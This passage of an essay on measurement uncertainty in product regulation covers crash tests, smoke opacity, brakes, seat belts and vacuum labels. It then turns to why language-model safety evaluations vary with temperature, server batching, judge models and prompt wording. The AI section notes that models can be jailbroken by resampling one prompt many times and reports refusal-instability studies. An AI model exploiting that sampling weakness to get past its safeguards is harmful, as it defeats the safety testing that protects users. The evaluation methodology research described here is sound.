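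A regulator with one car and one reading cannot make that calculation unless it trusts the carmaker's data. The carmaker and the regulator could therefore accept the same reading and uncertainty but disagree in good faith about whether the car complies.

Repeated testing can defeat a decision rule. Suppose a product's true value is 710, and its manufacturer sends it to laboratories whose errors are independent, each with a standard uncertainty of 27. Under simple acceptance, each laboratory has about a 36% chance of passing it. If the manufacturer tries three laboratories, the chance that at least one passes it is about 73%. To prevent this, the CPSC requires a manufacturer to investigate any failed sample before certifying the product, even if other samples passed, but this requirement works only if the commission can find out about the failures.

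### How carmakers leave a margin

The injury limits in Standard 208 contain no allowance for measurement uncertainty, so a car that scores 701 against a limit of 700 technically fails. The carmaker cannot know which car NHTSA will buy or what score the agency's laboratory will measure, so it designs the car to score well below the limit. A common industry rule of thumb is to aim for about 80% of the limit.

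Some invented figures show why a margin of that size is sensible. Suppose individual cars of a model vary with a standard deviation of 40 and the test adds an uncertainty of 27. The combined standard deviation is the square root of 40² + 27², or about 48. To keep the chance of failing a single NHTSA test to 1%, the carmaker must aim for an average of about 588. An average of 560, which is 80% of the limit, would reduce that chance to about 0.2%.

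The carmaker has in effect added its own guard band to a rule that doesn't have one. A less consistent test would force it to aim even lower, so scatter in the test makes the rule stricter for a careful company. This may make cars safer, but it is an odd way to set a safety level, because the extra strictness depends on the laboratory's equipment rather than on how people are hurt. It also gives carmakers a good reason to want better dummies.

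### What accreditation does not prove

If a regulation prescribes the test, an assessor checks whether the laboratory can carry it out, not whether the regulator chose the right test. In 1972 an excellent laboratory could have followed J963 exactly and still used a dummy with an arbitrary neck. The accreditation standard's requirement to validate methods helps most when a laboratory designs its own test. Even then, the laboratory validates the method for a stated use, and someone else may rely on the result for a different one.

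Accreditation also does not show that a particular result is correct. Assessors examine a sample of the work and return at intervals. Between visits, a technician can mislabel a specimen or sign for a check that never took place, and the paperwork can still look complete, as Dennis's certificates did.

CPSC's *Requirements for Accreditation of Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* emphasises that, under American law, a children's product must comply with the safety rules whether or not it has a certificate. A toy with too much lead in its paint is illegal even if an accredited laboratory has passed it.

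## 1973–2021: court challenges to measured results

The next important case after the crash-test dummy concerned inspectors who judged smoke by eye. In December 1971 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of raw material and a plume opacity of 10%, which means roughly that the plume could block no more than a tenth of the light.

Engineers had to sample the gas inside the stack to measure the dust, which one manufacturer said cost $10,000 to $15,000 for each filter unit. An opacity reading needed only a trained person standing some distance away. EPA had proposed grading smoke by the Ringelmann chart, a card printed with shades of grey, but it replaced the chart with percentages of opacity, according to an explanation of the final rules reproduced by EPA (2015).

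### Six inspectors and a clear plume

The cement manufacturers challenged both limits in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of the cases against US agencies. They said that no inspector could tell whether a plume's opacity was above or below 10%, citing a 1967 government study in which six trained inspectors rated a white plume of known opacity. When the true opacity was 0%, all six rated it above 0%, and three rated it above 20%. When it was 20%, five of the six rated it too high, including two who said almost 40%.

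Judge Harold Leventhal, who wrote the opinion, noticed that this evidence didn't quite fit the argument. The manufacturers claimed that readings became unreliable at low opacities, but the study suggested that they were poor at 20% as well. EPA's answer that many states already limited opacity was even weaker, because the limits it cited were all 20% or higher.

Leventhal accepted that opacity might be a cheap and fast way to spot possible violations. He distinguished this from making opacity a legal limit in itself, so that a reading alone could lead to enforcement. The court sent the rule back and told EPA to show that inspectors could measure 10% opacity "within reasonable accuracy". In a footnote, Leventhal borrowed the reasoning of the 1972 crash-test dummy ruling, although the Clean Air Act did not contain the word "objective".

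The dust limit also had measurement problems. EPA's contractor had tested a kiln in Oregon three times and recorded 0.535, 0.361 and 0.291 pounds per ton, so only one result met the limit of 0.30. These figures included material caught in a part of the sampling equipment that EPA later dropped from the official method. Excluding that material, the same three tests gave 0.247, 0.309 and 0.261, two of which met the limit. Both sets of figures could be accurate because they measure different quantities, so the limit has no definite meaning until the regulator specifies the sampling method.

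At another plant, in Pennsylvania, the contractor had reported 0.202. Ralph Striker, a consulting engineer for one of the manufacturers, calculated that the carbon dioxide in the measured gas could have come from only 22 tons of raw material an hour, while the kiln had reportedly used 44. He concluded that the contractor had measured only half the gas and that the true figure was about 0.404, above the limit. The judges said they were not competent to decide whether Striker was right, but they required EPA to respond to his analysis. They also wanted to know why EPA had relied on samples lasting at most 30 minutes when it planned to enforce a two-hour average.

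### How EPA calibrates an observer

EPA's solution for opacity was to test the inspectors in much the same way as NHTSA tests a dummy. Its Method 9, which it revised in 1974, works like this:

1. A smoke generator produces 25 black plumes and 25 white ones. A light meter in the stack, which technicians check against filters of known opacity, measures each plume.
2. The trainee writes down the opacity of each plume to the nearest 5%.
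3. The trainee fails if any reading is more than 15 percentage points out, or if the average error for either colour exceeds 7.5 points.
4. A successful trainee may work as an observer for six months and must then pass again.
5. At a factory, the observer stands with the sun behind them and looks at the densest part of the plume that contains no condensed steam. They glance at it every 15 seconds, and the result is the average of 24 readings in a row.

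At least three of the six inspectors in the 1967 study would have failed this test because their readings of the clear plume were off by more than 20 points. Inspectors, like crash-test dummies, either pass or fail certification, and nobody corrects their readings afterwards.

Averaging 24 readings does not correct for an observer who consistently reads high, and an average error of 7.5 points is large compared with a cement kiln's limit of 10%. But when EPA tested observers on white plumes, their averages were less than 7.5 points too high in 99% of trials and less than 5 points too high in 95%. Under Method 9, officials must take this accuracy into account when they decide whether a plant has broken the limit, which amounts to a guard band. An official who allowed for an error of 7.5 points would act against a kiln only if the average reading was above 17.5%.

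The manufacturers went back to court in the D.C. Circuit's *Portland Cement Association v. Train* (1975). They questioned whether opacity could be a valid standard when several qualified observers would give substantially different readings of the same plume. This time EPA had results from new tests with trained observers. An EPA report on readings at cement plants in 1974 describes an example of such work. Two observers, who had both qualified the month before, watched the stacks from different heights, distances and angles and against different backgrounds.

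The court upheld the limits. It found no good reason to consider opacity too unreliable for measuring pollution or helping to control it. EPA had meanwhile agreed to allow 20% opacity in some extreme circumstances, and its tests at seven cement plants had all shown that the dust limit was achievable. The judges emphasised that they were not experts and were reviewing EPA's conclusions with restraint, so the ruling is better evidence that EPA had researched the limits carefully than that the readings were accurate.

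The same court had found EPA's evidence for opacity readings insufficient in *Essex Chem. Corp. v. Ruckelshaus*, also in 1973. Courts seem to have become more accepting of the readings after the 1975 ruling. In a later dispute between California and the US Navy, excerpted in vLex's *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train*, a court cited that ruling for the view that such measures "are not too unreliable" for sources similar to the Navy's test cells.

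A certified observer's reading is still an opinion, and the 1972 definition of "objective" ruled out opinions. But EPA knows roughly how large the error is likely to be, and a factory can ask to see the observer's certificate. A certified observer therefore seems better than an unspecified dummy, even though the dummy contained instruments.

The approach depends on the light meter, which gives the correct reading for each plume during training. Without it, EPA could have checked only whether observers agreed with each other.

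### Truck brakes on a changing road

Even when a test relies entirely on instruments, its results can vary with its surroundings. NHTSA's Standard 121 required heavy trucks to stop within set distances on a dry surface with a skid number of 75 and a wet surface with a skid number of 30. The skid number measures the friction between tyre and road. In the Ninth Circuit's *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), truck makers and operators argued that the test was not objective because a road's skid number changes with time and use.

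The judges disagreed. They applied the 1972 definition literally and reasoned that a tester who exactly duplicated the conditions, including the skid number, would get identical results. But the vehicle safety act also required standards to be practicable, and the court held that this test was not. A manufacturer could not be sure of matching NHTSA's surface, so it would have to test its trucks on a slicker road than the rule required.

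NHTSA replied that it allowed for this by testing on a stickier surface, with a skid number of 85. Stopping distance is roughly inversely proportional to friction, so this would shorten a truck's stop by about 12%. That margin was useful and much more definite than the agency's 1971 promise to investigate differences between dummies. The court still rejected it because it was only an informal assurance that a later administrator could abandon. NHTSA could probably have met much of the objection by writing the margin into the standard.

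The court also struck down the required stopping distances from 60 miles per hour because most manufacturers needed antilock devices to meet them, and surveys of trucks and trailers in use had found that 48% to 65% of the devices were not working. In a letter that November, NHTSA explained that the rest of Standard 121 remained in force. New antilock and stopping-distance requirements did not start to take effect until March 1997, according to NHTSA (1996).

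### One seat belt, two positions

In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998), the company and the regulator agreed on every measurement but disagreed about whether the car complied. Standard 210 covers the anchorages that attach seat belts to a car. To test them, a laboratory fastens the belt around an L-shaped metal block that represents a person's pelvis, increases the pull to 3,000 pounds over 30 seconds, and holds it for 10 seconds. The standard did not specify where on the seat to put the block.

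Chrysler tested its 1995 Cirrus and Dodge Stratus designs with the block against the seat back, and they passed. NHTSA's contractor moved the block forward to keep the buckles and webbing from breaking, although the standard allowed it to replace the webbing with wire rope. In correspondence published by NHTSA, Chrysler said the contractor had placed the block about 4 inches from the seat back. In that test, one rear anchorage failed after about 24 seconds at 2,829 pounds, roughly 6% below the required load.

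Chrysler then repeated the test with the block forward and its anchorages failed too, so the result was reproducible. Chrysler argued that it had followed a permitted procedure and passed, not that the contractor had made a mistake. As in the iPhone dispute, the two sides had tested under different conditions.

NHTSA ordered a recall of about 91,000 cars. It relied on a 1991 notice that said anchorages must be strong enough with the belt "at any adjustment", since a belt could be at any adjustment in a crash. By the time of the court case, NHTSA argued that a car had to pass with the block anywhere from 2 to 6.5 inches from the seat back. It took this range from Standard 208, which requires belts to fit people from an average six-year-old to a very large man.

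The trial judge found that Chrysler could not have known this but ordered the recall anyway. The appeals court reversed the order. It held that constitutional due process requires fair notice before the government takes someone's property, and that an expensive recall takes property just as a fine does. The legal test was whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the requirement with "ascertainable certainty". The 1991 notice didn't mention the block, and nothing in Standard 210 pointed to the range in Standard 208. NHTSA's diagram of a typical test showed the block against the seat back, and the agency had tested cars that way before.

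This ruling was narrower than the 1972 one. The court left Standard 210 in place, did not call NHTSA's range unreasonable, and left the agency free to write the range into the rule for future cars. NHTSA had not claimed a safety defect in the cars, which would have been a separate ground for a recall. The decision seems right, because a strength limit is incomplete without the position of the load.

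### Dyson and the empty vacuum cleaner

In 2013 the European Commission adopted a regulation that required energy labels on vacuum cleaners from September 2014. A model's energy class depended on how much electricity it used and how well it picked up dust. Laboratories measured both with an empty dust receptacle.

Dyson makes bagless vacuum cleaners that spin the dust out of the air. In a conventional machine, dust clogs the pores of the bag and weakens the suction. Dyson said that its own machines performed equally well empty or loaded, but that testing machines empty overstated the performance of its competitors' products. Dyson sent the Commission a comparison of 80 vacuum cleaners in 2012 and asked the EU courts to annul the regulation in 2013.

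Dyson favoured an existing European test, set out in section 5.9 of the standard for vacuum cleaners. The laboratory feeds dust into the machine until one of three things happens:

- an indicator on the machine shows that the receptacle is full;
- the pressure measured inside the machine has fallen by 40%;
- the machine has taken in 100 grams of dust for each litre of usable space.

Different machines may therefore stop at different levels. A two-litre machine could take up to 200 grams, but one with a sensitive indicator might stop much sooner. According to a note in the standard, the test does not represent a specific point of filling and only indicates how a machine performs as it fills.

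In *Dyson v Commission* (2015), the General Court of the European Union ruled against Dyson. The regulation at issue required "reliable, accurate and reproducible" methods, and the judges said that only round-robin tests, which they called circular tests, could show whether a method was reproducible in practice. Laboratories had run such tests with empty receptacles, but the court found that they had not run them with loaded ones. It said that Dyson had relied on a single laboratory test. Because the Commission had broad discretion on technical questions, the court asked only whether the Commission had made a manifest error, and found none.

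The judges were less convincing about whether the test was realistic. The directive behind the regulation was meant to inform buyers about energy consumption "during use". The court replied that nobody can test a vacuum cleaner without using it, even for the first time. That is true, but this reading would make "during use" almost meaningless.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned the judgment in May 2017. Bion reports in *Court of Justice asks General Court to re-examine Dyson case* that the judges thought the lower court had distorted Dyson's position by saying it relied on one laboratory. They held that the Commission had to measure performance in conditions as close as possible to actual use, which meant filling the receptacle to some level. The Commission also had to take into account the scientific validity of the results. The judges could not decide whether the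 loaded test was reproducible, so they sent the case back.

The General Court never answered that question. It treated the two requirements as cumulative, so a lawful test had to use a partly filled receptacle and also produce valid results. The Commission's test failed the first requirement, so the court did not need to consider the second. The court annulled the whole regulation because the test could not be separated from the rest of it (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court annuls the regulation on the energy labelling*, 2018). The annulment took effect in January 2019.

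### Were the doubts about dust justified?

Dyson then claimed €176.1 million in damages. To win, it had to show that the Commission's breach was sufficiently serious, so the court again considered whether the loaded test was reliable. In *Dyson and Others v Commission* (2021), the General Court of the European Union decided that the Commission had had legitimate doubts about the test's reliability. A 2009 report for the Commission had found no acceptable definition of a full receptacle. The international working group on vacuum cleaner standards had discussed problems with reproducibility in 2008 and 2012. Its members also worried that future machines might detect the test and change their electricity consumption.

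The Commission had accepted section 5.9 in a separate regulation on how long motors last. Dyson said this proved the method was reliable. The court answered that checking whether a motor outlasts a fixed threshold is a different task from comparing the energy performance of models.

The most useful evidence came too late to influence the Commission in 2013. In February 2019 the European standards body CENELEC reported on round-robin tests that measured airflow with receptacles empty, half loaded, or loaded with 200 grams of dust. The results became harder to reproduce as the dust load increased. The court used this report only to confirm that the difficulties were real. A review for the Commission in June 2019 found that loaded machines picked up less dust but used less electricity, two effects that partly cancelled out in the energy rating. Testing with an empty receptacle may therefore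 have misled buyers less than Dyson believed.

Dyson appealed. Tamara Ćapeta, an Advocate General who gives the judges independent advice, sided with the company. In her view, the Commission knew that testing vacuum cleaners empty would mislead consumers, and it could not justify the test by saying that no other was available (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Ćapeta*, 2023). The judges disagreed and dismissed the claim for good in January 2024, ruling that the difficulty of interpreting the directive and the technical complexity of the problem could excuse the error (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Energy labelling of vacuum cleaners*, 2024).

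The outcomes are compatible because a careful regulator could have made the same mistake as the Commission in choosing an unlawful test. But together they left the Commission without a ready replacement for that test, which was repeatable but not representative enough to be lawful. The more representative alternative did not yet give sufficiently repeatable results.

### Repeatable or representative?

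An invented example shows why this conflict is hard to avoid. Suppose that in ordinary use a bagless machine picks up 80% of the dust and a bagged machine 72%. When tested with empty receptacles, both pick up 85%, and laboratories agree closely, with a reproducibility standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Buyers cannot learn from the empty-receptacle test which machine is better in ordinary use, however many laboratories repeat it.

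A loaded test is less consistent but clearly better for helping people choose. It gives the correct averages of 80% and 72%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If a different laboratory tests each machine, the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, and the better machine scores higher about 92% of the time. Averaging four laboratories' results for each machine would raise this to more than 99%.

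Differences between laboratories can make false claims hard to prove. If the maker of the bagged machine falsely claimed 80%, citing its own laboratory, an inspector's laboratory might measure 72%. Two laboratories testing identical machines could differ by up to about 11 points, so the inspector could not prove from this result that the claim was false. The EU directive required labels both to inform buyers and to allow authorities to check them.

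The American cases contain the same conflict. NHTSA wanted seat-belt anchorages to hold for children and large adults. Testing for that range is more realistic than testing with the block in one place, but it gives laboratories more positions to choose from. A regulator can manage this by listing the positions and requiring a car to pass at each one. EPA managed the variation between its observers by certifying them and averaging their readings. Both solutions take time and money and require the regulator to decide in advance which variation matters.

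The 2019 review suggested another option for vacuum cleaners, which was to simulate the effects of a partly filled receptacle. A laboratory might, for example, restrict the airflow by a fixed amount instead of adding dust, which would be much easier to repeat. But if the laboratory applied the same restriction to every machine, it would treat a bagless machine as though it clogged like a bagged one, and the test would miss the difference that Dyson wanted it to measure.

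## Why a language model gives different answers to the same prompt

A laboratory has to use fresh dust each time it tests a loaded vacuum cleaner, but it can send a language model exactly the same text twice. The model's answers may still differ. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software chooses words at random. The rest comes from tiny rounding differences on the server that runs the model, and it can persist after the tester has turned off random word choice.

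### Deliberate randomness

The model gives each possible next token a score. The software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between the scores. If the chances of "Sorry" and "Sure" are 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they become about 99% and 1% at 0.5. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so every answer starts with "Sorry". At higher temperatures, it picks tokens using a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. A tester who records the seed can in principle repeat the same choices.

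In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much temperature and random seed affect refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, using four temperatures and five seeds at each, and a judge model sorted the 70,080 answers into refusals, partial answers and full answers. At a temperature of 1, between 13% and 24% of requests got different verdicts with different seeds, depending on the model. The total score varies less, because switches to refusal partly offset switches away from it.

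Most of the unstable requests were borderline. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same verdict. About 89% of the requests involving copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. A test collection with many borderline requests will therefore give a noisier score for the same model.

### Testing only the most likely answer

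Setting the temperature to zero to reduce this variation also changes what the test measures. Beyer and colleagues report that most research on attacks uses this setting. Suppose each of 200 harmful requests has a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer at the temperature customers use. A test at zero would find no harmful answers, while customers would get one in about ten attempts. Beyer and colleagues note that people can often break leading models simply by asking for many answers to one fixed prompt at a temperature of 1.

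Testing at temperature zero can also overstate how often a model gives a harmful answer. If that answer has a 60% chance, a test at zero will record it every time. Larsen's models complied least often at the highest temperature, perhaps because their answers had become less coherent. Testing at zero, like testing a vacuum cleaner empty, makes the result easier to repeat but less representative of ordinary use.

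### Rounding on a busy server

Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same answer. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because servers save time by handling several people's requests together, and the group, or batch, changes. If a server processes exactly the same batch twice, it normally gets exactly the same results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the explanation engineers often gave, that the chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, is wrong for language models.

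*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. When a chip has only one request, it may split a sum between two processors to keep both busy, and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). When it has four requests, each processor can take whole sums and add a, b, c and d in turn. The order affects the rounding, and a tester cannot see or control who else is using the server, so the rounding is effectively random.

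The differences are too small to matter unless two tokens are almost equally likely. But a model continues from its own earlier words, so one changed word can alter everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. The next words gave Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in eight.

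That difference is harmless, but in a safety test the near-tie may be between "Sorry" and "Sure". At a temperature of zero, 5% to 12% of Larsen's requests still got different verdicts across the five seeds, although inconsistent grading by the judge model explains some of these differences. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%) changed.

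### Fixing the order of the arithmetic

A server can avoid this problem with **batch-invariant** computation, which adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab used it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. It is slower because the chip can't always use the quickest method for each batch. In a separate speed test, a server that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one.

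Later estimates of the slowdown differ widely. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant computation cut a server's output by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a fall of 56% when one of 11 requests needed a reproducible answer, and suggests that this may be why companies largely confine the technique to debugging and verification. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built the technique into its own system with minimal loss of speed. In November 2026 Xin and colleagues reported that existing reproducible modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. A safety laboratory handles far fewer requests than a commercial service, so it could probably use even the slower versions.

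The reliability of reproducible modes is a bigger concern than their speed. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested these modes in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. They compared the models' raw token scores, which can differ slightly without changing the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups gave identical scores every time. For Gemma 3 4B, all four failed in every kind of test. One vLLM set-up gave matching scores in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the server split the prompt into pieces of different sizes. Qin and colleagues built a system that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, but it is slower than the ordinary modes.

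These methods also mainly improve repeatability within one laboratory. Zhao and colleagues' method guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software, with the model divided among the chips in the same way. Two laboratories with different chips could each get perfectly repeatable answers that differ from the other's.

### A judge that failed its own checks

The most careful study of this noise is *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026). Its original purpose was to test whether a model could tell, from part of a worked arithmetic solution, whether the final answer would be right. Zhu and Zhang first had to show that the model acting as judge gave consistent readings. They preregistered the required level of consistency, meaning they fixed it before running the checks. The judge fell short of that level in both attempts, so they never started the original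 study.

In the first attempt, the judge gave each of four solutions a probability of being correct, and Zhu and Zhang ranked the solutions by those probabilities. They then repeated some of the measurements in the same session, still at a temperature of zero, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. Across 31 groups of solutions, the median correlation was 0.400, and 29 groups fell short of the required 0.90.

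The probabilities had hardly moved, with a median change of 0.007. The rankings changed because the solutions being ranked barely differed. In about 84% of the tasks, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, and the closest two probabilities in a group typically differed by about 3 parts in 10 billion. Zhu and Zhang simulated averaging up to 748,000 readings, and the rankings still never met the requirement in 500 tries. The figure of 0.400 is therefore at least as much evidence that the measurand was badly chosen as that the model is unstable.

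For the second attempt, the judge ranked ten solutions in a single answer. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests, waited at least 24 hours and sent the same requests again, byte for byte. Only 78 of the rankings matched exactly, when 99 were required. The technical information returned with the answers had not changed.

Most of the differences were small. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by a swap of two adjacent solutions, the judge picked the same best solution 95 times, and 98.6% of all pairs stayed in the same order. If Zhu and Zhang had been free to choose a measure after seeing the results, they could have used the same data to call the judge almost perfectly stable.

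Waiting overnight made no measurable difference to how often the rankings agreed. The researchers had at first suspected that the provider had changed something overnight, so they sent the 100 requests five times on each of two days. Full rankings agreed about 80.5% of the time within a day and 80.0% between days. Over five further days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%, although one of those days was noticeably less stable than the rest. Two runs on the same afternoon would therefore have shown much the same disagreement as runs on different days.

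Zhu and Zhang then sent the requests to four providers, ten times each. Some providers return an identifier that is supposed to show which server set-up produced the answer.

| Provider | Median same-day agreement | Identifier returned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 87.9% | One constant value |
| OpenAI | 85.0% | 19 values in one day |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 77.5% | None |
| Mistral | 74.0% | None |

The identifiers did not help predict agreement. OpenAI's rankings agreed 85.4% of the time when the identifier was the same and 88.4% when it was different. While preparing the comparison, Zhu and Zhang also found a provider that accepted only a temperature of 0.6, and four cases in which a service did not behave as documented.

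A further test ran an open model on a separate server with vLLM's batch-invariant mode switched on. Rankings agreed 98.7% of the time when the server was otherwise idle, but only 89.3% when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. The lower figure is within about two points of the best commercial provider's. Both figures leave out badly formed rankings, and counting those as disagreements lowers them to 92.8% and 83.0%. The version of vLLM was much older than the one Qin and colleagues tested, so a current server might do better.

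Server load can clearly cause disagreement of this size, but Zhu and Zhang do not claim that it did so on the commercial servers, which they could not inspect. They tested the self-hosted arrangement with only one model and one type of chip. Every task was arithmetic in a single language, and the near-ties came from their own choice of tasks. The four models differed in ability, and the table does not rank their quality. Zhu and Zhang also warn that the 52,988 logged requests in the two original attempts are not the sample size.

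They advise measuring the noise before setting a pass mark, but do not conclude that judge models are useless. They estimate that a pilot using about 2% of their requests would have shown that neither of their pass marks could be reached. Safety verdicts are probably more stable than these rankings, because a verdict of "harmful" or "not harmful" is closer to one comparison, while ten solutions make 45 pairs and a single swap changes the ranking.

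### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A laboratory that allows one attempt per request would report an attack success rate of about 1%, and one that allows 100 would report about 63% for the same model, so the definition of the measurand has to include the number of attempts.

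The temperature belongs there too. At zero, 100 attempts are little more than one attempt repeated 100 times, and the calculation no longer applies.

Laboratories that agree on all this can still reach opposite verdicts by chance. Suppose two of them each make 300 independent trials on the same model, and each passes it if no more than three succeed. With a true rate of 1%, the expected number of successes is exactly three. Each laboratory has about a 65% chance of passing the model, so the chance that one passes it and the other fails it is

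2 × 0.647 × 0.353 ≈ 46%

With more trials, the two laboratories would disagree less often about some models. If a model's true rate is 1.5%, they disagree about 45% of the time with 300 trials each, but only about 2% of the time with 3,000 trials and a pass mark of 30. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the same as the pass mark, they would still disagree about half the time however many trials they ran.

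Physical test results vary too, and regulators can accept this if they have measured the variation and the pass rule allows for it, as a guard band does. Here, a regulator with a 1% limit could fail a model only after seven or more successes in 300 trials. A model exactly at the limit would then fail about 3% of the time, and two laboratories would disagree about it only 6% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 2%, twice the limit, would pass about 61% of the time. The regulator could reduce that risk by paying for more trials.

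Language models are easier to test than cars in one respect, because a laboratory can prompt a model thousands of times without wearing it out, and can copy it exactly if the developer provides the file.

### What repetition repairs

Repeating a test averages out the model's random choice of words, but it can't make up for a small set of requests. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on similar requests is about 42% to 58%. Repeating the same 150 requests would narrow this interval only slightly if most of them nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

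Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this limit for computer programming. They gave 99 problems to 16 models, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each, and an automatic judge checked all 15,840 programs. If N is the number of problems and R the number of runs, the uncertainty of a model's score is

variance = (B + W ÷ R) ÷ N

B measures how much the chance of success differs between problems, and W measures how much the outcome varies when a model tries the same problem again. Adding problems reduces both parts, while adding runs reduces only the part containing W. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so W was small. Even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most.

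This assumes that the score is meant to apply to programming problems in general. If it applies only to those 99 problems, B no longer counts as uncertainty, and repeating the test can remove nearly all the uncertainty that remains. A safety rule would likewise have to specify whether it covers a model's behaviour on a published list of requests or on harmful requests of that kind in general. The public presumably cares about the second, but the first is much easier to prove in a dispute.

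Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would matter more at a higher temperature. Still, the models Larsen tested gave the same verdict with all five seeds for 76% to 87% of the harmful requests even at a temperature of 1, so safety tests may well have a similar limit. But a few repeats are worthwhile, because a tester cannot separate B from W with only one run. Larsen recommends one answer per request at a temperature of zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

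Repeating a test does not correct an error that affects every run in the same way, such as a poorly worded prompt or a judge model that is always too lenient.

### A different model under the same name

Running more trials also won't reconcile two results if the provider changed the model between tests. Suppose a company's laboratory records 5 successes in 1,000 trials in March, and a regulator's laboratory records 30 in June using the same method. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The provider may have replaced the model between the tests. If so, both results could be right, and further trials in June would only measure the new model more precisely.

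A model's name is weak evidence that the model has not changed. Zhu and Zhang explain that an undated name is often a pointer that the provider can redirect to a newer model. A dated name is stronger evidence because it usually fixes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. But the provider can still change the software that runs them, and Anthropic warns in documentation cited by Zhu and Zhang that this can produce "minor differences in observable behavior". The strongest evidence is a copy of the weights on the tester's own server, with a hash (a short code computed from the file) to prove that nobody has altered it.

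Normal variation between runs makes an unannounced change to a model harder to detect from outside. In Zhu and Zhang's first two-day test, agreement between runs on the same day ranged from 73% to 83% with no sign that anything had changed, so a modest change to the model could easily go unnoticed. Zhu and Zhang advise testers to record the model name returned with every answer. This would reveal when a general model name had been redirected to a different version, but not when the model behind a dated name had changed.

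Apple's software update also changed the iPhone 12 without changing its name. But Apple announced the update, and anyone who kept a phone with the old software could have tested the two versions side by side. Once a provider withdraws an old language model from its servers, an outside laboratory can test it against the new one only if the provider has kept a copy and will share it.

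## Prompts, settings and the first government cross-checks, 2023–2026

Two laboratories can test identical copies of a language model, average out its random choices and still get different scores because they ask the questions differently. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of test questions, such as the capital letters, the spacing and the marks that separate a question from its answer. The accuracy of Llama 2 13B, a fairly small open model, varied by up to 76 percentage points, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the gap between the best and worst formats reached 56 points, but the median gap across 53 tasks was only 6.4.

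Rewording the instructions had similar effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes tests of 20 models in which different wordings of the same instruction changed which models scored best. Larger models were also affected, with Llama 2 70B scoring 45 points higher on its best prompt than on its worst.

### How much of the effect came from the scoring

Part of this variation came from how researchers scored answers. Many older tests use simple rules, such as searching for an exact phrase or comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each permitted answer. A model that gives the right answer in an unexpected form gets no credit.

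Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, put the same questions to seven models in 12 different wordings. They scored the answers both with the usual rules and with a judge model, which compared each answer with the correct one. On a multiple-choice science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge model. Carefully designed rules can also work well. For mathematics, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

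*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports a similar result from 140,000 answers by four models. Much of the difference in accuracy between formats depended on whether the scoring program could read the answer.

Individual answers can change even when the average score is stable. When human annotators checked a sample of the answers that Hua and colleagues collected, they gave the same verdict under all 12 wordings for 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on the hardest science test. The other answers switched between right and wrong, but the switches largely cancelled out in the total. They would matter little to a regulator that set a limit on the total score, but they would matter if the regulator's case depended on a particular answer.

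Newer models are still somewhat sensitive to how a question is written. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in eight standard tests without changing the correct answers, and gave them to models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025. On the six multiple-choice tests, they measured how far accuracy fell from the original questions to the worst alteration of each kind. Misspellings and spacing errors lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.4 points for Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5. A single alteration changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

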